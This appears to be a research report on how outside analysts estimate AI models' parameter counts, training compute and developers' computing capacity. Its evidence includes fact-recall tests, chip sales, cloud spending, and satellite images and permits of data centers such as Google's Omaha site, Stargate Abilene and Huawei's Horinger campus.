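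Li, who works at the company Pine AI, proposes estimating a model's parameter count by testing its recall of obscure facts. A model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened by reasoning, so to answer correctly it must have stored the fact, which takes parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, down to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists, and later removed 89 that proved ambiguous or wrong. Across 93 models of known size, every tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. That relation barely changed between 2023 and 2026, so the method avoids the drift that makes benchmark imputation unreliable.

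Li also left out each of the 93 models in turn, a much larger test than Epoch's. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86 percent of the estimates were within a factor of 3, but some were far off. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, with 70 billion parameters, came out at about 490 billion, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, at about 18 billion. Letting a model reason before it answers can also change the estimate. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, which on Li's scale makes the same model look 12 times larger.

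For closed models the results are as follows, in trillions of parameters.

| Model | Estimated size | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 | 1.1 to 11.2 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 2.0 | 0.6 to 6.3 |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 | 0.6 to 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.75 |

The estimate in the last row is almost certainly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 is estimated at nearly four times the size of Opus 4.8, and Li explains that the later Opus models more often decline to answer, which the test can't distinguish from not knowing. The estimates at the top of the table are also uncertain, because only two of the models used for calibration have more than about a trillion parameters. Li also found that different penalties for wrong answers fit the models of known size about equally well but change the estimates for closed models by a factor of 2 to 3.

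Even an accurate count of total parameters would leave training compute highly uncertain. Li's questions measure total parameters, because a mixture-of-experts model stores facts in all its experts, but training compute depends on active parameters and tokens. GPT-5.5's interval is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. If between 5.5 and 9 percent of them are active, as in DeepSeek's V3 and V2, and OpenAI trained on 15 to 36 trillion tokens, the operation-counting formula gives 7 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fortyfold range. The true figures may well fall outside these assumed ranges.

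### Did GPT-5 take less compute than GPT-4.5?

In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that GPT-4.5 "very likely used more training compute than GPT-5". It had almost no information about GPT-5's training, so it argued from what OpenAI could do and had reason to do. Better post-training made it possible to beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller model. Applying the same post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023.

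The technical part of this argument is fairly sound. Epoch calls the tenfold compute saving from post-training a rough estimate based on limited data, and says it varies by benchmark, but a much smaller saving would still have made it possible to train GPT-5 with less compute. The part about OpenAI's motives is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

A shortage of chips is weaker evidence than it seems. You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used about half of them for three months. That is a good reason to doubt a run that large. But Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 needed at most 100,000 H100s, a fifth of that fleet, so OpenAI had enough GPUs for another run of the same size. The Transformer article also isn't independent confirmation, because it draws heavily on Epoch's work.

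The largest unknown is post-training compute. For OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that post-training used between 1 and 30 percent as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI also mentions an estimate that this kind of compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, 1 percent becomes 100 percent in eight months, and GPT-5 came out eleven months after the first reasoning model. GPT-5's post-training could therefore plausibly have used anywhere from 10 to 200 percent as much compute as its pretraining, or possibly more.

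OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's pretraining compute either. If it was similar to that of GPT-4o, which Epoch puts at 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the possible totals look like this:

| Pretraining (FLOP) | With 10% post-training | With 100% | With 200% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |

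The middle row centers on roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a fair median for GPT-5. Whether that is less than GPT-4.5 depends on which estimate of GPT-4.5 is used. Only one of the nine combinations exceeds 1.2 × 10²⁶, the low end of the hardware estimate, while three exceed the imputed figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵. The hardware estimate is the better of the two, so "probably less" seems right and "very likely" seems a little strong. If GPT-4.5 generated training data for GPT-5, counting the compute behind that data, including GPT-4.5's own training, would make GPT-5's total larger by definition.

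### What the public record holds for 2026

Epoch AI grades its estimates as confident, likely or speculative, meaning within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, depending on how much guessing they required. If a developer reports everything except utilization, the estimate is still graded confident, because utilization varies little between large runs. Another ambiguity, such as an unknown number format, can lower the grade to likely. An estimate that rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for the hardware and the length of the run is usually speculative. A single grade covers compute, parameters and dataset size and reflects the least certain of them, so a reliable compute estimate can have a low grade. Epoch AI marks speculative models with a small question mark on its graphs, but readers who copy only the number lose that warning.

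Epoch AI also keeps a public list of models that it believes took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, with slightly different grades. Of the 33 entries, nine have the top grade, and none of these comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The estimates for seven others rest on benchmark imputation alone. Eight have no estimate, only an argument that they must have exceeded that threshold. For OpenAI's video generator Sora, the argument is that people preferred its videos to those of a Meta model trained with slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP, and that OpenAI had more than enough chips.

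In late November 2026 the newest models on this list still dated from mid-2025. Part of the gap is due to neglect, since Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and is missing even though Epoch has an estimate for it elsewhere. Epoch still updates its wider database and says it generally adds major models within two weeks of their release. But the list also stops at about the time its methods stopped working, because the leading companies were releasing reasoning models, whose scores can't be converted into compute estimates, and publishing too little for a direct calculation.

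The growth trend now implies larger training runs than any that are publicly known. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, still reports that the training compute of leading language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have grown from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to about 3 × 10²⁷ by September 2026. Yet that month Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run. Either growth has slowed or there are larger runs that outsiders haven't been able to measure, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

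There is very little public evidence about the training compute of particular 2026 models. Li's figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 are among the newest, but they are for model size, not compute. Some informal guesses for the year's largest models exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, but they are based on the chips a company could have used. McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a reason to distrust such guesses, though it allows for exceptions. Epoch predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but outsiders have no published figure to check the prediction against.

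The studies Epoch AI published in November 2026 were mostly about chip shipments, data centers, company spending and model capabilities rather than training compute. For most of those subjects, researchers can still examine sales reports, financial accounts and buildings.

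## What do chip sales and spending reveal about a developer's computing power?

Most companies that make, buy or rent out AI chips are publicly traded and must publish accounts, which provide evidence of a developer's computing power even when it discloses little about its models. Epoch AI uses these accounts to estimate how many chips the chipmakers' revenue represents, which companies own those chips, and which developers use them. This gives an estimate of a developer's total capacity, which limits how large a training run it could have carried out.

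### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI chips and servers every quarter. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI uses managers' comments on earnings calls to split the total among chip types, then divides each part by an estimated price per chip. Nvidia publishes no price list, so much of the uncertainty comes from the price estimate. Epoch assumes that an H100 sold for $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024, so $10 billion of sales could represent about 310,000 to 400,000 chips.

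Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million chips from the next generation, Blackwell, excluding sales to China. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100, so the model's total was equivalent to 10.7 million H100s, 7 percent below the 11.5 million implied by Huang's figures. The Blackwell estimate, which was 15 percent too low, is the fairer test because Epoch had already taken Huang's figures into account when it set its Hopper prices.

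Google's chips, called TPUs, are harder to count because neither Google nor its supplier, the chip company Broadcom, publishes the number. Google designs the chips and buys them from Broadcom, which does the physical design and orders them from the factory. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, and its executives put custom chips at around 65 percent of that, or $13 billion. Epoch attributes roughly $12 billion to Google, based on analysts' estimates and how fast Google's capital spending grew.

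To get a price, Epoch adds up what the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly cost Broadcom, then allows for Broadcom's profit margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A TPU that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50 percent margin and about $14,300 at 65 percent, and Epoch AI considers both margins possible. The mix of TPU versions matters even more. Google paid about $4,100 for a v6e, its cheaper recent version, and $12,000 for the more powerful v7, and Epoch relies heavily on conversations with experts to judge how many of each Broadcom delivered. Epoch's changelog describes one revision that raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5 percent but their computing capacity by 36 percent, because Epoch assumed that Google had moved to advanced versions sooner.

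Amazon doesn't report separate revenue for its own Trainium chips. Epoch's first estimate for the Trainium2, based mostly on data centers, was about 1.8 times the number Amazon disclosed a month later.

### From chips to owners

Nvidia doesn't publish how much each customer buys, but it often comments on its largest customers as a group. For the quarter that ended in January 2025, it said that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI takes the term to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A year later Nvidia attributed slightly more than half to "hyperscalers", a group that also includes Meta. Meta alone probably accounted for around 13 percent in 2025, so the other four companies' share had fallen even though the two reported percentages are almost the same.

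Financial analysts have estimated how the group's purchases divide among its members. Epoch adjusts their figures to fit Nvidia's remarks and each company's capital spending. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, Meta 13 percent, Amazon and Google 9 percent each, and Oracle 7 to 8 percent. Epoch raised Meta's share from the analysts' earlier estimate of 11 percent because the lower figure would have meant that Nvidia's chips made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in a year when AI was driving that spending up. Epoch also adds 3 to 6 percent to the largest customers' chip counts because they pay less per chip.

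These steps still leave moderate uncertainty about how much computing power a single owner has. Epoch estimates that Meta's Nvidia chips were equivalent to 1.43 to 2.38 million H100s at the end of 2025, with both ends of the range within about 30 percent of the middle estimate. For ranges like this, Epoch assumes that Nvidia's largest customers kept the chips they bought and that smuggled chips came from smaller buyers.

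Not every chip a company owns is running. After a sale, another firm may have to build the chip into a server, and the owner then has to install it. Epoch AI assumes this takes between half a quarter and two quarters. The delay matters because sales are growing fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the capacity of all AI chips sold worldwide at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and by the end of 2025 the total was around 20 million. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of those would have been running if the delay was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two.

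### OpenAI's capacity, by power and by spending

Chip ownership figures don't show how much computing power a developer rents. For OpenAI, researchers can instead estimate computing power from the company's published power capacity, which was 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts at the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert those figures into chip counts.

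OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multiyear contracts, so Epoch assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200, the most common form of Blackwell, needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. One gigawatt can therefore run about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to do the work of 1.2 million H100s. Epoch's results imply just over a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt for the 1.3 gigawatts OpenAI added in 2025, which is consistent with Blackwell displacing Hopper, the H100's generation, that year.

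CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, publishes enough data to check Epoch's estimate of power per chip. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips, nearly all of them Hoppers, and 290 megawatts of power, or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch's estimate for the same chips, calculated from server specifications, is about 1 percent lower.

OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 by this method, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts refers to IT power alone or to the power of whole buildings, including cooling. Epoch puts a 90% probability on IT power. If the figure covers whole buildings, the estimate falls to just over a million H100-equivalents.

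The alternative is to start from OpenAI's cloud bills, which were reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025:

H100-equivalents = annual spending rate ÷ (price per H100-equivalent-hour × 8,760 hours)

The bills cover whole years in which OpenAI's fleet was growing, but the formula uses the rate of spending on the last day of the year. If spending grew at a steady pace, the annual rate was about $10.2 billion at the end of 2024 and $24.4 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch uses a range of growth patterns and the rental prices at the time.

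| Date | From power | 90% interval | From spending | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 | 276,000 to 485,000 | 506,000 | 297,000 to 773,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.64 million | 1.14 to 2.41 million |

The two estimates for 2025 differ by only 6 percent. Given how wide their intervals are, some of that agreement is probably luck. For 2024, the spending method gives an estimate about a third higher than the chip sales method does.

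Rental prices could explain that gap. At $10.2 billion a year, 506,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $2.30 an hour each, and 384,000 would cost about $3. H100 rentals fell from around $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. If OpenAI was still paying 2023 prices under long contracts, the smaller fleet would match its spending. Spending may also have risen more sharply in 2025 than it would have with steady growth, which would make the rate at the end of 2024 lower. Rounding explains less, because a true figure of 0.65 gigawatts instead of OpenAI's stated 0.6 would raise its capacity by only 8 percent. Epoch prefers the power method because OpenAI stated its capacity for those dates, whereas annual spending must first be converted into a rate for each date.

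Nvidia's annual report offers loose support. It mentions an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" whose cloud purchases brought Nvidia "a meaningful amount" of revenue. OpenAI uses the same phrase to describe itself. The 1.74 million H100-equivalents would be about 13 percent of the capacity Epoch estimates Nvidia had sold by then.

### Five developers compared

Epoch has made similar estimates for four other developers. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired.

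| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000 to 787,000 |

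SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all of its chips were in two data centers near Memphis, and SpaceX has published how many it installed there. Even so, Epoch AI gave a slightly lower figure, 615,000, when it announced the dataset in September 2026.

Google DeepMind's interval is so wide because Google publishes neither the number of its chips nor how much of their time goes to its AI lab. Epoch estimates that Google had 3.42 million H100-equivalents running, with an interval of 2.62 to 4.55 million. Some of the half that serves Google's cloud business still counts as DeepMind's, because it runs the lab's Gemini models for business customers. The other half also runs advertising, search and translation. Epoch guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the internal half:

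3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million

The first of those percentages could be anywhere from 20 to 60, and the second from 40 to 80. Outside evidence narrows these ranges only a little. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training takes about 40 percent of Google's compute. If Google's cloud business uses half of the total, that training would take four fifths of the other half, leaving little for Google's consumer chatbot and advertising systems. Either the estimate or the assumed even split is therefore probably wrong. Google's parent company also reported $16.8 billion of central expenses in 2025, mostly for shared AI research, but that figure includes salaries.

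Meta's interval is slightly wider still relative to its estimate, for the same reason. Many of Meta's chips run the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch calls its own range for the AI lab's share, 33 to 80 percent, "pretty rough".

### A conflict over Anthropic

Epoch bases its 2025 estimate of Anthropic's computing power on a guess by OpenAI, a competitor. In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, only 42 percent of what OpenAI spent.

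Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year and so paid for only a few months of it. It also uses many Trainium chips and TPUs, which tend to be cheaper than Nvidia's. OpenAI and the press may also have counted different things. Bias in the memo is a less likely explanation, because OpenAI was writing to its own investors and had reason to make Anthropic look small, yet the memo makes Anthropic look larger than its spending suggests.

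Assuming steady growth, Anthropic's bills imply that it was spending about $10.8 billion a year by the end of 2025. At $1.60 per H100-equivalent-hour, roughly the price that the same calculation gives for OpenAI, that would pay for about 770,000 H100-equivalents, which is below Epoch's interval. Epoch's estimate of 1.19 million would require a price of about $1.04 per hour. Two Amazon sites probably supplied 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium chips, and Anthropic rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so 770,000 looks too low. Still, a figure somewhat below Epoch's 1.19 million would fit all the evidence better.

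### Spending figures from 2026

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, made public in October 2026, replaced press reports with official numbers. Compute cost the company $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The second quarter accounted for $5.6 billion of that (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), which leaves $3.3 billion for the first. The second-quarter bill alone was more than four fifths of the reported bill for all of 2025.

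Converting these bills into chips has become harder because prices have changed so much. In August 2025, long-term rentals cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent-hour. From October 2026, Google is renting 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. If those are Blackwells, as Epoch presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent-hour. Anthropic's second-quarter bill would pay for 1.6 million H100-equivalents at $1.60 but only 570,000 at $4.50. The estimate of 570,000 is implausible, since Anthropic probably had around a million at the end of 2025 and has added more. But outsiders can't narrow the range much further without knowing how much of the bill comes from older, cheaper contracts.

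Anthropic's future commitments, which Forlini puts at $542 billion to $567 billion, are even less useful for this purpose. Some contracts last up to 20 years, and others don't start until 2028 or later. The company has also begun to lease data centers of its own through partners, which may make its bills harder to compare with earlier ones.

OpenAI president Greg Brockman testified that the company's compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, about three times the previous year's. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing capacity to more than triple. Newswav's *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* gives a longer-term spending total but no capacity figure.

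A company's total spending is a poor proxy for its spending on compute. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures that Stan cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Treating all of that as cloud spending would have produced an estimate about twice OpenAI's actual computing capacity.

### How large a training run could OpenAI have done?

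Suppose that OpenAI had set aside a quarter of its capacity at the end of 2025, or 435,000 H100-equivalents, for a single run of 100 days. An H100 has a maximum 8-bit speed of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. At 35 percent utilization:

435,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about five times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

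| Assumptions | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the fleet, 100 days, 35 percent utilization, 8-bit | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Same, at either end of the capacity interval | 1.9 or 3.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Same, but 16-bit arithmetic | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Same, but a tenth of the fleet | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Same, but the whole fleet | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |

Uncertainty about OpenAI's computing capacity matters much less than uncertainty about the share that goes to one training run. Outsiders have almost no evidence about that share for any particular model, but the evidence on how developers generally divide their compute suggests that a quarter is far too high.

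Serving users, or inference, takes a large part of a developer's compute. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and inference. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training that year and $2.7 billion on inference, or 40 percent of the total. Downing puts the inference share at under a third in the first half of 2026. Smaller developers with fewer customers devote a smaller share to inference. By the same kind of accounting, it was 21 percent of compute spending at MiniMax and 5 percent at Z.ai in the parts of 2025 that their listing documents cover.

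Final runs then get only a small part of the research compute. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025. If final runs took the same 9.6 percent that Denain and Wu estimated for 2024, they cost about $770 million in total. At $2 per H100-equivalent-hour and 35 percent utilization, that would buy about 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, or half as much in 16-bit. The ceiling for one run is more than twice the likely total for every model OpenAI released in 2025. The share may have changed since 2024, but it would have to more than double for the total to reach that ceiling.

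Other developers have also used far less compute than their hardware allowed. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it said would train leading models. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, used 32,000. For Anthropic, the calculation assuming a quarter of its 1.19 million H100-equivalents gives a ceiling of 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the ceiling was at least 18 times too high for those models.

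A ceiling on a developer's computing power can still rule out extremely large training runs. Even if OpenAI had stopped serving users and halted every experiment, its chips at the end of 2025 could barely have reached 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. The ceiling is much less useful for deciding whether a leading developer's model passed 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size needs only about 17,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days in 8-bit arithmetic, or twice as many in 16-bit. Each of the five developers had more than ten times that capacity by the end of 2025.

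## What do satellite images, permits and power supply show?

Chip sales and cloud bills show roughly how much computing capacity a developer has, but not where it is. Developers usually put the chips for a large training run close together because thousands of them have to exchange data over fast connections. A building full of AI chips can use as much electricity as a small city and turns nearly all of it into heat. Outsiders can photograph the equipment that supplies the power and removes the heat, then estimate how much computing the building can support.

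### Finding and recognizing a site

Researchers usually hear about a site before they look for it. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its database of AI data centers, lists news reports, company announcements, social media posts and older databases as the usual starting points. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They then compared the buildings there with those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centers they noticed while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

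From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or factory: large, with a flat, pale roof. Analysts tell it apart by its combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. The cooling units are boxes with fans on top and sit on the roof or beside the walls. The generators, usually diesel, stand in rows and have no visible fans. The substation, which connects the site to the grid, is typically an open gray lot with transformers and cables. A similar building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. These signs vary by country; in China and the United Arab Emirates, for example, operators often put substations indoors.

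Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten meters per pixel, enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting cooling fans requires about 30 centimeters per pixel, and recent images that sharp usually cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

Permits give some details that satellite images don't. In the United States, data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists how many there are and how powerful each one is. Operators often install enough backup power to cover the site's peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less. Applications may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings, which images can't show before construction starts. However, plans change, and some local governments don't put their permits online.

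### From fans to chips

Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the type of cooling, the number and diameter of the fans, and the floor area of the unit. The next steps are simple arithmetic:

cooling capacity = capacity per unit × number of units

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

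total facility power = IT power × facility overhead

IT power, the peak power of the computing equipment alone, is a little lower than the cooling capacity, because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies. Total facility power is higher than both, because the cooling equipment needs electricity too. Epoch AI usually uses a facility overhead of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

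To get from power to chips, analysts need to know or guess the type of chip:

chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = chips × maximum 8-bit FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The overheads in the first formula cover the ordinary processors, memory and networking around the AI chips. A server with eight H100s has a rated power of 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Adding 14 percent for the other computing equipment gives about 1,450 watts per chip, the figure Epoch AI used for OpenAI's data centers.

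One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. Cooling capacity lies somewhere between IT power and total facility power, so the cooling overhead at a Google site should be between 1 and 1.2. With a value of 1.1:

210.5 MW ÷ 1.1 ≈ 191 MW of IT power

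The computing capacity then depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, using a mix of four Google chips. The table applies that ratio to the one building and compares the result with those for two Nvidia chips.

| Chips | H100-equivalents on 191 MW |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 132,000 |
| Google's mix at Omaha | 160,000 |
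| Nvidia GB200 | 228,000 |

A photograph of the roof can't show which row is right. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from its estimates of what the company owned, allowing one quarter between sale and installation. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft building running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. Any mistake in the ownership data therefore carries over into the data center estimates, so agreement between the two is weak evidence about chip types. Product names can also lead to errors. Nvidia's GB200 combines two B200 chips, but industry sources that report "50,000 GB200s" usually mean 50,000 single chips, which is also how the table counts them. Reading such a report literally would double the estimated capacity.

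### How accurate are the power estimates?

A permit for the Omaha site provides a direct check. It gives the cooling towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The model's estimate of 210.5 megawatts is within 1 percent of the true cooling capacity. Epoch AI has found the true capacity in only one other case, where its estimate was also nearly perfect. Two cases are few, and they test only the first step, so the chip count could still be wrong even if the cooling estimate is accurate.

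For other sites, analysts have a less direct reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The model's results fall between 77 and 118 percent of these values. This range makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI tuned it partly on the same data, and the largest error was bigger before tuning. Epoch AI's further analysis is a better guide, and suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. Product specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of 2, because the same cooling unit can remove very different amounts of heat depending on how the operator runs it.

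Several kinds of evidence can narrow the range. For Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that Oracle runs for OpenAI, Epoch AI collected six estimates of total facility power. Some came from direct reports of power capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The highest is 37 percent above the lowest, which is good agreement for such different methods.

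The worst error Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, its analysts applied the model for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which look similar from above but remove much less heat. The error was easy to notice because it was so large, but the analysts might well have accepted an estimate that was only 50 percent too high.

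### Announcements compared with images

In its study, the Federation of American Scientists compared company announcements with satellite images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. It announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed earth and the outline of the site. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel visible from above was only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but Khazna also pushed back its schedule, from a working data center by the third quarter of 2025 to an initial phase in December 2026.

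The second case was xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024 the local utility published a satellite image marking an 8-megawatt substation and a planned 150-megawatt one. Later images show a third substation about as large as the planned one, so Federation of American Scientists researchers could infer another 150 megawatts. The inference worked because the utility had already labeled a similar substation. The utility's May 2025 statement that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts and had requested 150 more supports it. Estimates from the cooling equipment alone were much less precise, ranging from roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

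The study also reports that xAI had permits for only 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research AI hardware policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from above. The study responds that images can still confirm what a company has built and support broad estimates of capacity.

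That reply answers only part of the objection. Heim and Pilz seem to have been too pessimistic about power capacity, given how well the cooling model performs. But they were right about chips, because analysts still have to infer the type from sales data or company statements. According to the study itself, images are also poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch or tracking what happens inside after construction. The study's endorsement of the cooling method isn't fully independent, because its author had worked on Epoch AI's database.

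### Horinger, a site in China

Analysts have less evidence for China, where they can't count on detailed permits or company accounts. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a campus in Inner Mongolia belonging to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Its three zones have nearly identical three-story buildings, so floor area alone would not distinguish them. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because it has far fewer cooling towers than the other two, and modern AI servers can use more than ten times as much power as average servers in the same space. For the four finished buildings in the other zones, the cooling model gave an estimate of 286 megawatts of IT power.

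Satellite images also show signs that the buildings were running. One shows what appears to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored "ghosts", which indicate that they were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates this evidence building by building and concludes that three of the four were running by August 18, 2026. Epoch AI expects the last to start in December.

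A working building may still have empty racks, so Epoch AI multiplies the capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district. This reduces it from 286 megawatts to 216, of which the three buildings already running account for 170. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month delay, to infer which chips were inside. Their result was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The upper bound is almost four times the lower, but still far below the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest site.

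The result depends heavily on the assumption that the chips are Huawei's. If the same 170 megawatts supplied Nvidia GB200s, the three buildings would have about 203,000 H100-equivalents, well above the interval. As a consistency check, Cottier and Bye note that by August, Horinger would have used about 11 percent of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold, which is plausible for one of the largest data centers in China. But that check relies on the same sales estimates used to identify the chips.

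### What goes unseen

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 the database had grown to 86 sites and 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79 percent, so the database may be missing 21 to 70 percent of the world's AI capacity.

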